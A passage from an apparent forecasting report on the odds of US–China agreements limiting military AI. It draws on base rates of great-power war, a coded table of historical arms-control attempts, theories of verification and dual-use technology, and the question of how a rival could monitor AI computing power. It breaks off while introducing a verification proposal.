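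A constant hazard is also a simplification, but the theory gives little basis for choosing a replacement. Organski first thought the challenger would attack before overtaking the leader, but in 1980 he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacked afterwards. Later work by the same school found that the risk rises before the overtaking and falls after it, and Levy considers the matter unresolved. If the later work is right, the yearly risk of war between the United States and China depends on whether China has already overtaken the United States, which in turn depends on how one measures power.

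### The break after 1945

Nine of the first ten rivalries ended in war, compared with three of the last six. Neither of the two that began after 1945 did. NYU's list also has two cases from after 1945, both peaceful. Hanania, who also counts the Belfer Center's candidate cases, finds one war among seven rivalries since the mid-twentieth century.

The last two cases could both have been peaceful by luck. If the four peaceful outcomes had fallen at random among the sixteen rows, the chance of that would be 4/16 × 3/15, or 5 per cent. In Hanania's longer list of 30, the chance of so few wars among the seven recent cases is about 0.4 per cent. These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because people chose 1945 as the dividing line after seeing where the wars stopped. Some of the candidate cases may also involve lesser powers. Even so, a real change seems more likely than luck.

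According to the Belfer Center, most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction for the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, though some emphasise distance, reconnaissance that reduced misunderstandings, or limits that both sides recognised. Allison calls war between modern great powers "madness" because of nuclear weapons. In his review of Allison's book, MacDougall asks whether that means we should discount cases from before the nuclear age. A forecast should largely discount them, and all twelve wars began before that age.

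Nuclear deterrence does not explain every peaceful outcome, and it does not always prevent war. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, and the case file attributes its peaceful rise to economic integration, military restraint and American protection. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not. India and Pakistan both had them when they fought over Kargil in 1999, which the Correlates of War Project counts as a war. These wars suggest that nuclear weapons make a large war less likely but do not rule out a limited one, which could still pass the Belfer Center's threshold of 1,000 deaths a year.

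Trade is a weaker explanation. NYU attributes the long peace partly to the rules-based order, which gives states ways other than war to get what they want, and counts economic interdependence as part of that order. Integration probably helped reassure Germany's neighbours. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war, and Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 despite depending on American oil. The United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace with little trade. Trade between the United States and China is therefore only a modest reason to lower the estimate.

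Hanania believes that any one of his three objections, to the definitions, the omitted variables and the selection of cases, is enough to invalidate prediction. The recounts suggest that vague definitions and missing cases mostly widen the range of estimates. Only the change over time rules out using the 75 per cent figure for two nuclear-armed rivals.

That leaves very little evidence. The two rivalries since 1945 lasted a combined 81 years without a war. When the count is zero, a common convention is to add half an event, which gives 0.5/81, or 0.6 per cent a year and 6 per cent in ten years. The Cold War is by far the closer parallel, and its 45 years alone give 1.1 per cent a year and 11 per cent in ten years. Both estimates are imprecise, because even if the yearly risk were 3.6 per cent, or 31 per cent over a decade, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no war in 81 years.

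A correction of this size matters far less for cooperation than how often rivals reach agreements at all. In the earlier example with invented shares, lowering the chance of war from 75 to 25 per cent raises the chance of an agreement from 50 to 70 per cent. With the lower pair of shares, the same change raises it from 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

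## Counting agreements on new technologies instead of wars

Whether rivals fought a war doesn't reliably predict whether they agreed to limit weapons. Seven of the sixteen rivalries in the Belfer Center's file began in the twentieth century or continued into it. The table sorts these seven by whether the rivals fought and whether both sides accepted a peacetime limit on some military technology during the rivalry.

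| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides accepted a limit | United States and Japan (naval treaty of 1922); Britain and Germany before 1939 (naval agreement of 1935) | United States and Soviet Union (several treaties); Britain, France and Germany since 1990 (treaty on conventional forces in Europe) |
| No such limit | Japan against China and Russia; Britain and Germany before 1914 | Britain and the United States |

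Two of the four rivalries that ended in war produced a limit, as did two of the three that stayed peaceful. These shares can replace the invented ones in the earlier formula for the chance of an agreement. If the chance of war is 75 per cent, the chance of an agreement is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.67, or 54 per cent. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the chance of an agreement is 65 per cent.

Even the direction of that small effect depends on one coding decision. Britain, France and Germany were already allies when they signed the treaty on conventional forces, so it arguably did not limit a rivalry between them. If it is coded that way, the share for peaceful rivals drops to one in three, and the chance of an agreement becomes 46 per cent when war is likely and 35 per cent when it is not.

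### Two naval negotiations

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, built or under construction. All three were building fleets they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. It set a similar ratio for aircraft carriers, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and stopped most battleship building for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to add fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, sees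 two motives. The limits on ships and bases benefited all three countries by making it harder for any of them to attack across the Pacific, while the ratio favored the two stronger navies at Japan's expense. Japan had asked for seven tons for every ten American tons, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew it would settle for six.

The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and it put no limit on destroyers or submarines, so the competition moved to those ships. It also let each navy turn some unfinished battleships and battle cruisers into aircraft carriers. Two of the Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, were converted this way. A conference in 1927 failed to extend the limits to smaller ships, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 did so only partly.

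The signatories could not inspect one another's shipyards. They only had to tell one another when they started a replacement ship and how large it would be. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest that governments may have expected to see such large ships being built for themselves. Without inspections, the treaty is a pledge without verification (level 3) on the five-level scale, although a more generous reader could call it a verified limit (level 4). Maurer notes that Japan cheated on its naval commitments between the wars.

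Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start. Japan gave notice in December 1934, walked out of the talks on renewal a year later, and was free of all limits from the end of 1936. For fourteen years the treaty had limited the weapon that all five navies considered decisive, but two of the signatories were at war five years after it ended.

Britain and Germany had tried something similar a decade earlier, without success. Germany had been building a battle fleet since 1898, and the race became more expensive after 1906, when Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete. The two governments discussed a slowdown from 1909, and in February 1912 Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin for talks. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war on the Continent. Britain would only promise not to join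 an unprovoked attack on Germany. The talks failed, and that spring the German parliament voted for more ships. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a one-year "holiday" from building in 1912 and again in 1913, but neither proposal succeeded.

In both the Anglo-German and the Washington naval talks, the rivals were spending heavily and could count each other's ships. The talks differed in the political concessions they involved. Germany asked Britain to give up its freedom to help France, which Britain valued more than the savings on battleships. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that a government that sees its adversary wants an arms agreement will try to demand concessions elsewhere in return. The Washington talks also involved a wider settlement, in which Britain ended its alliance with Japan, but all the parties could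 accept the terms.

Such links may still lead rivals to negotiate. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet-American nuclear competition, which produced decades of negotiation, with the nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, which produced no arms diplomacy at all. Of the three explanations it tests, only one accounts for much of the difference: the superpowers treated their weapons as part of their overall relationship, whereas Britain and France mostly kept the naval race separate from theirs. Trump and Xi already discuss AI alongside trade and energy. That makes talks more likely, but the Anglo-German case suggests that it can also make an agreement require concessions too large to accept.

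### Seventeen attempts

The next table lists attempts by rival great powers to limit or share a new technology, meaning one within roughly forty years of its first use. The selection and coding are original to this report. An attempt counts if the governments negotiated, even if they reached no agreement. A renewal shares a row with the original agreement, but a new attempt after a failure gets its own row. Levels follow the five-level scale, on which 3 is an unverified pledge and 4 is a verified limit. No attempt in the table stopped at level 2.

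| Year | Technology | Level | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Bombs dropped from balloons | 3 | 5 years, the agreed term |
| 1899 | Shells that spread poison gas | 3 | 16 years, until gas warfare began in 1915 |
| 1909–12 | Battleships (Britain and Germany) | 1 | No agreement |
| 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | 3 | 14 years |
| 1925 | Use of gas and germ weapons | 3 | Still in force, with some violations |
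| 1930 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | 3 | 9 years, until war in 1939 |
| 1932–34 | Bomber aircraft | 1 | No agreement |
| 1946 | Atomic energy | 1 | No agreement |
| 1963 | Nuclear tests above ground and under water | 3 | Still in force |
| 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | 3 | Still in force |
| 1972 | Missile defences | 4 | 30 years |
| 1972 | Long-range nuclear missiles | 4 | 54 years, through later agreements and with gaps |
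| 1972 | Biological weapons | 3 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it |
| 1972–75 | Spacecraft docking | 5 | 3 years, ending in one joint flight |
| 1978–79 | Anti-satellite weapons | 1 | No agreement |
| 1987 | Intermediate-range missiles | 4 | 31 years |
| 2015 | Theft of commercial secrets by hacking | 3 | About 2 to 3 years |

Thirteen of the seventeen attempts (76 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 53 to 90 per cent) reached at least a pledge. Three (18 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 6 to 41 per cent) produced a verified limit. That number rises to five (29 per cent) if the treaties of 1922 and 1963 also count as verified because each side could largely watch the other from outside.

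Several rows concern the same technology. Balloons and bombers are both ways of bombing from the air, and gas, battleships, nuclear explosives and nuclear missiles also appear twice. Merging these pairs leaves twelve technologies. Rivals at some point reached at least a pledge on eleven (92 per cent) and a verified limit on two (17 per cent). The pledge rate is higher per technology than per attempt because governments that failed once often tried again. Britain failed to agree on battleship limits with Germany in 1912 but succeeded with other naval powers in 1922. A forecast with a near deadline should use the rate per attempt, since there is little time for a second try.

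Reaching an agreement is also easier than keeping one. Eight of the seventeen attempts (47 per cent) led to a limit that the great powers mostly kept for ten years or more. The Biological Weapons Convention isn't one of the eight, because the Soviet Union violated it throughout its first decade.

Whether the talks on anti-satellite weapons count as a failure depends on the coding. American and Soviet negotiators met three times, in Helsinki, Bern and Vienna. The Soviet side wanted the American space shuttle treated as a possible weapon, and the two could not agree on whose satellites to protect. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any prospect of a fourth round. But both countries cancelled their anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s, and Scharre and Lamberth, who look at whether states held back, list the episode as a success by tacit cooperation. The table records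 only whether states reached an agreement. A forecast of whether states will sign a text would also miss this kind of restraint.

Their longer list of 36 attempts since 1899 is a useful check on the table. By a rough count, it describes 23 (64 per cent) as successful or generally successful. It includes weapons that were not new and agreements that the largest powers refused to join, such as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but it leaves out most talks that produced no agreement.

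The United States and the Soviet Union made nine of the seventeen attempts, including every one that went beyond a pledge, so the rate for verified limits describes only one pair of countries during one period. The table omits bans on expanding bullets (1899), nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971), environmental warfare (1977) and blinding lasers (1995) because few armed forces badly wanted these weapons, which made agreement comparatively easy. Including them would raise the rate for pledges from 76 to 81 per cent. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to control it, and the United States and China clearly both want frontier AI.

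### The cyber pledge of 2015

The most recent attempt, like a forecast about AI, involves the United States and China and concerns software. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and by the summer of 2015 US officials were threatening sanctions. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, he and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. They also set up a hotline and regular meetings between ministers. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, which both countries continued.

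Chinese hacking of American companies did fall, but the security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that a sharp drop in break-ins by groups based in China had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may explain the decline just as well as the pledge does. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the pledge, and that December prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers.

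The case suggests that the two governments can agree on a pledge about a digital technology within months when one of them faces a definite penalty and the pledge allows what both want to keep doing. It is weaker evidence that such a pledge changes behaviour, and this pledge lasted a shorter time than any other limit in the table.

### Technologies that nobody tried to limit

Every rate so far counts only technologies that governments chose to negotiate about. This creates selection bias, because governments are more likely to negotiate where they see some hope of success. They also publish their treaties but often say little about failed attempts, so some failures are probably missing. Five more failed attempts would lower the rate for pledges from 13 in 17 to 13 in 22, or 59 per cent.

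A much larger group of technologies was never negotiated over at all. No great powers are known to have held talks on limiting sonar, jet engines, night-vision equipment, precision-guided bombs, stealth aircraft or satellite navigation when these were new, though all of them changed how armed forces fight. If there are m such technologies, rivals reached at least a pledge on a share of 11/(12 + m) and a verified limit on 2/(12 + m).

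| Technologies nobody tried to limit | At least a pledge | Verified limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 17% |
| 12 | 46% | 8% |
| 50 | 18% | 3% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% |

There is no correct value of m, because it depends on how finely one divides technology. Counting stealth coatings and stealth engines separately, for example, gives a larger number. But the low rates at the bottom of the table fit what specialists say about arms control in general. Scharre and Lamberth call it the exception rather than the rule. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, catalogues every formal arms control agreement she could identify since 1713. It lists about 225, or fewer than one a year among all the world's states, including terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

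The right denominator for AI depends on how far the United States and China have gone towards an agreement. A forecaster who knew only that a new military technology had appeared should start from the lower rates. The two governments have at least talked about AI, so it no longer belongs with sonar, but they have not opened negotiations on a limit, which is where most rows in the table begin. The estimate therefore multiplies the chance that they seriously negotiate by the chance that they then succeed. If the chance of serious negotiations were 50 per cent, an invented figure, the chance of at least a pledge would be 0.50 × 0.76, or 38 per cent, and the chance of a verified limit would be 0.50 × 0.18, or 9 per cent.

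### When adversaries agree

In her book, Vaynman examines why adversaries sometimes negotiate limits, though they usually just compete. She argues that agreements become more likely when a government grows less sure what its adversary wants, often because of political change inside the adversary's country.

Vaynman describes two paths to an agreement, and in both a government becomes less certain whether its rival would cheat. In "risking", the government starts out believing there is, say, a 90 per cent chance of cheating, so it signs nothing. If the rival then gets a new leader or faces mass protests, the estimate may move towards 50 per cent. The rival may be no friendlier, but a deal now has a real chance of working, and the government may take the risk if it can get close monitoring. In "hedging", the government starts out thinking cheating is unlikely, say 10 per cent, and relies on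 an informal understanding. When its estimate moves towards 50 per cent, it wants the understanding in writing, with some exchange of information but nothing very intrusive.

Vaynman's main example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In September of that year, President Ronald Reagan's advisers met him with a list of unresolved issues. The top issue was how much verification to demand, and they disagreed over whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had similar doubts. Late in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress meant for American policy. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987, and it included inspections. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped them reach an agreement.

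Vaynman also studies India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. In a statistical chapter, she tests whether pairs of states become more likely to sign agreements after a change of leader or cabinet, or after demonstrations, riots and strikes. She concludes that such volatility makes agreements more likely on average, even when nobody can tell whether a new leader will be better or worse.

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put more weight on trust. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, they examined 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They attribute the 1990s cluster to mutual trust at a time when both sides felt highly vulnerable. Either explanation fits that decade, since the collapse of the Soviet Union brought both better relations and great uncertainty. Vaynman's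 explanation fits the missile treaty better, because each side still had serious doubts about the other when it signed.

American and Chinese officials mostly assume the worst of each other, so the relevant path is risking. If Vaynman is right, on anything they consider important the two governments would probably accept either close monitoring or no agreement at all. Hostile rivals did sign unverified pledges in 1967, 1972 and 2015, as the table of attempts shows, but those pledges either covered something neither side urgently wanted, such as bombs in orbit, or were poorly kept. A pledge on a minor use of AI therefore looks much more likely than one on training frontier systems.

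Her argument also suggests that an opportunity for agreement could open when the Chinese Communist Party holds its next congress, due in 2027, or when the United States gets a new president in January 2029. A forecast that runs to 2030 covers both events.

Domestic politics can also block an agreement. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, argues that leaders will not negotiate restraints when compromise would hurt them more at home than it would help them abroad, and that polarisation has brought the United States close to that point. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an arms agreement that no significant group in Congress would oppose. Vaynman's claim could still be true, because it is about averages across many countries and three centuries. A change of leader in Beijing might make Washington more willing to risk an agreement, but the Senate could still refuse to ratify it. A pledge between two presidents,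 like the one in 2015, does not need Senate ratification, but it can lapse when either president leaves office.

### How agreements end

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had taken effect in 2011 and held each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, with on-site inspections and regular exchanges of data. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the monitoring in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Tefera and colleagues note that the expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

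None of the three verified limits in the table is still in force. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 because it wanted protection against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. It left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned. According to Perkovich, Russia tends to cheat and the United States tends to withdraw. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a deal between two powers comes under strain when other countries acquire the weapon, as with the 1987 treaty, which did not bind China.

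The older unverified treaties on nuclear tests, weapons in orbit and gas are still in force. Governments insisted on verification for the weapons they most wanted, which are also the ones they have most reason to return to, so the survival of the unverified treaties doesn't show that verification makes agreements fragile.

The three verified limits lasted 30, 54 and 31 years, counting the successive missile agreements as one. Three endings in a combined 115 years is a hazard rate of 2.6 per cent a year, so a verified limit would have about a 23 per cent chance of ending within ten years of its signature. Forecasting whether a verified limit will be in force in 2040 is therefore different from forecasting whether the two governments will sign one by 2030, because a limit could be signed and then end before 2040.

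### Nuclear weapons as the main comparison

Much of the writing about AI agreements uses nuclear weapons as its model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The choice of model greatly affects the base rate, as dividing the table of attempts shows.

| Attempts | At least a pledge | Verified limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, missiles and missile defences | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
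| Everything else | 8 of 11 (73%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |

The rate at which pledges were reached is about the same for nuclear and other technologies. Verified limits were reached in about half of the nuclear attempts and in none of the others. These samples are small, so the true gap may be narrower. The 95 per cent intervals are 19 to 81 per cent for the nuclear attempts and 0 to 26 per cent for the others. Still, anyone who gives a verified limit on AI a high probability is relying on the nuclear cases.

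According to Hatz, supporters of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that both technologies could cause harm on a global scale, have civilian and military uses, and grew out of scientific breakthroughs with great strategic value. Nuclear weapons are also the best-documented example of something that two hostile powers limited even though each considered it essential. Some of the works that Hatz reviews compare advanced chips to the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, since both are physical inputs that few countries can make.

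Opponents reply that AI is not a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. A promise to use "no AI" in war would be like a promise in the late nineteenth century to use no industrial technology. Nobody could have said what such a promise covered, and no army would have kept it. Hatz adds that private companies lead AI's development and that there is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Weisiger, writing about arms control in general in January 2024, argued that it took the Cuban missile crisis to make leaders feel the danger of nuclear war, and he saw nothing comparable pushing the great powers to negotiate.

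Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. Nuclear weapons also greatly increased state power, and the superpowers still limited them, but they did so after each had enough to destroy the other, when a few hundred more would have made little difference. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly say that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Neither the United States nor China yet regards its AI as so capable that further gains would make little difference.

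Hatz defends the analogy more modestly, arguing that a comparison can be useful without being close because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which past schemes failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a good reason for a diplomat to study nuclear history, but it does not justify using the nuclear rate as a base rate, which requires the cases to be alike in whatever produced the outcome. Péczeli (2024) also borrows from the nuclear record, but proposes using its tools to manage competition in new technologies rather than limit their development. That would mean notifications and rules of behaviour more often than ceilings.

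Scharre and Lamberth suggest a better comparison, the specific weapons that came out of industrialisation. States never tried to ban the internal combustion engine or chemistry, but they did negotiate over submarines, aircraft and gas. Simple bans on a whole category of weapon did better than rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others, such as those for submarines and bombing, which collapsed in wartime. By this standard, an agreement on one well-defined use of AI is quite plausible, but an agreement on frontier AI as a whole has poor precedents.

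For a pledge, then, there is no need to settle on one comparison. For a verified limit on frontier AI, the starting rate should be well below the 50 per cent for nuclear attempts and closer to the 18 per cent for all attempts, even before allowing for the chance that negotiations never begin. The time that earlier limits took is another reason for a low figure. The first verified limits on nuclear weapons came 27 years after the first atomic bomb. For gas, the gap was 78 years, from its first large-scale use in 1915 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A verified limit on frontier AI by 2030 would come eight years after the release of ChatGPT, faster than either.

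## How verification changes the estimate

All three verified limits in the table of attempts covered nuclear missiles or defences against them. One reason may be the danger of nuclear war. Another is that missiles were unusually easy to check. A forecaster who accepts this second reason has to ask how easily one government could check another's AI.

### Why rivals arm when both would rather not

As Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, arming is puzzling for the same reason as war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states would both gain by agreeing on its likely outcome without fighting. Similarly, if two rivals each build a hundred missiles and end up as evenly matched as before, both would have been better off building none. Yet states spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output. Arming is the bigger puzzle because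 it is almost universal, whereas war is rare.

The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat, but Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain why governments refuse inspections that would catch cheating. Although a government can't easily prove its intentions, it can open a shed to show that there are no missiles inside. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once and neither side would need to trust the other.

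Verification can involve a transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal what a rival could exploit. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm, and another watches it and can respond with weapons of its own, sanctions or war. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that it deters it, which they call the transparency requirement. Monitoring must also reveal so little that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement. If satellites and spies already provide enough transparency, the watched state can stay closed to inspectors and the trade-off between the two requirements does not arise. Otherwise, an agreement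 is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the watched state.

### A monitoring level that fails both tests

A one-round example with invented payoffs shows how an agreement can fail. Suppose a limit on some weapon is worth 10 points to each state, and an arms race is worth zero. A state that cheats gains 30 points unless its rival catches it in time, in which case the arms race resumes and it gets nothing. If monitoring catches cheating with probability p, cheating is worth 30 × (1 − p) on average. The inspecting state could also break the agreement and use what its inspectors had learned, which is worth 25 × p.

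| Chance of catching cheating | Value of cheating | Value of exploiting full inspections | Value of exploiting limited inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 15 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 70% | 9 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 3 | 22.5 | 10.8 |

Both states keep the agreement only if neither cheating nor exploiting is worth more than 10. Monitoring has to catch at least 67 per cent of cheating to deter it, but full inspections are safe only up to 40 per cent, so no level works. A level of 50 per cent, for example, would not assure one state and would be unsafe for the other.

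The last column covers a different kind of inspection, such as an instrument that shows only whether a missile is of a banned type. This inspection lowers the value of exploiting to 12 × p, and any level from 67 to 83 per cent now supports an agreement. The two states trust each other no more than before, and successful cheating still brings 30 points.

If monitoring revealed nothing useful, the states could raise p to 100 per cent, and cheating would be worth nothing however large the prize. Coe and Vaynman draw the same conclusion from their full model, even for a decisive weapon that a rival could build quickly. In their theory, an agreement over a larger prize needs more monitoring, but the size of the prize prevents an agreement only if that much monitoring would reveal too much. This bears on the common argument that the prize from AI is too large for any agreement to hold.

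### Iraq and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear work before the war, and inspectors learned of other hidden work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

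Full inspections would have provided the proof, but they would also have endangered Saddam. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger of inspections to the regime, and nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

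The recordings are strong evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors for reasons other than hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman go further, claiming that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because proof that Saddam had disarmed might not have satisfied a government that was already trying to remove him.

The talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles are a better test, because the trade-off changed while the rivals stayed the same. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed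 inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly protecting waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later account of the same treaty emphasises each side's doubts about the other. The two accounts are compatible, because doubt could have made an agreement worth trying while the new inspections made it safe.

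The theory is hard to test cleanly. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it, and officials who dislike a treaty can always say that inspections would expose secrets. Their three settings (Iraq, the Cold War and the years between the world wars) account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they include only a handful of negotiations. Still, the theory explains why rivals between the wars limited battleships, which spies could watch being built, but not aircraft. It also suggests that closed states will resist inspections most, because they have more to hide. China today resembles the Soviet Union in this respect more than it resembles the United States.

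### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features determine how much this complicates arms control agreements. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, an agreement needs more monitoring. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who looks at one use learns about many others, which makes monitoring more dangerous to the state that allows it.

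Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed category over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes: long-range missiles since 1970 and early spacecraft. Both led to agreements | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many led to agreements with no inspections or tightly restricted ones |
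| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Three led to agreements | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and spacecraft since 1970. One led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons belong in the bottom right cell, the "dead zone". A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so a ban would have needed inspections. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that such inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian work in space.

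Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from outside, and any sign of its purpose will be in its code, so a rival would need access to its inner workings. Because AI is also spreading through armed forces and industry, that access could expose other weapons and commercial products. They recommend rules on how states use AI rather than on what AI they possess, because others can see the effects of its use. But by the time anyone detects a violation, the harm has already happened.

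None of the five dead-zone episodes produced a verified limit. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 0 in 5 runs from 0 to 43 per cent, so the count alone does not rule out a verified limit. AI is also not among the 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe predicted that it would fall in the dead zone, but their study excluded technologies, such as electricity, that mainly improve other weapons, and AI resembles these in some ways. Their reasons for the prediction are therefore more informative than the count.

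### Two agreements of 1972

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspections, so each government would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

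A similar idea had failed eight years earlier, in 1964, when the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, verified by inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. The inspections would have covered space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities as Soviet missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The explanations are hard to separate, because better cameras and more distinctive rockets would both have made missiles easier to identify in satellite photographs.

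The satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the interim agreement froze launchers and set no limit on warheads. Both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals kept growing.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature a month before the missile agreements. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons but allows them for medicine and defence. A laboratory can use the same equipment for either purpose, and nobody can tell from a satellite photograph what is growing inside. The convention did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in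 Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

The Soviet Union broke the missile-defence treaty too. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States caught this violation before the radar was working, whereas the germ programme ran for nearly two decades before Moscow admitted it.

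The two cases also differed in more than verification. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing an unverified ban, whereas both countries still wanted missiles. The difficulty of verification seems to have affected the kind of agreement the two governments signed more than whether they signed one.

### What a rival could observe about AI

Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A rival could look for the buildings and power supplies, and with the other side's cooperation it could count the chips and measure how heavily they were being used.

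Other parts of AI development are harder to detect. Algorithms and data take up almost no space, and a small team can train a narrow system, or run a powerful existing one, on relatively few chips. A satellite can find a large data centre, but little is visible from outside to show whether its chips are training a new system or answering customers' questions. Satellites had a similar limit in 1972, when they could count missile silos but not warheads.

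Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore base their proposal on computing power. The team, most of whom work at the RAND Corporation, reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. Under the proposal, AI companies and cloud providers would declare their large collections of chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check four things:

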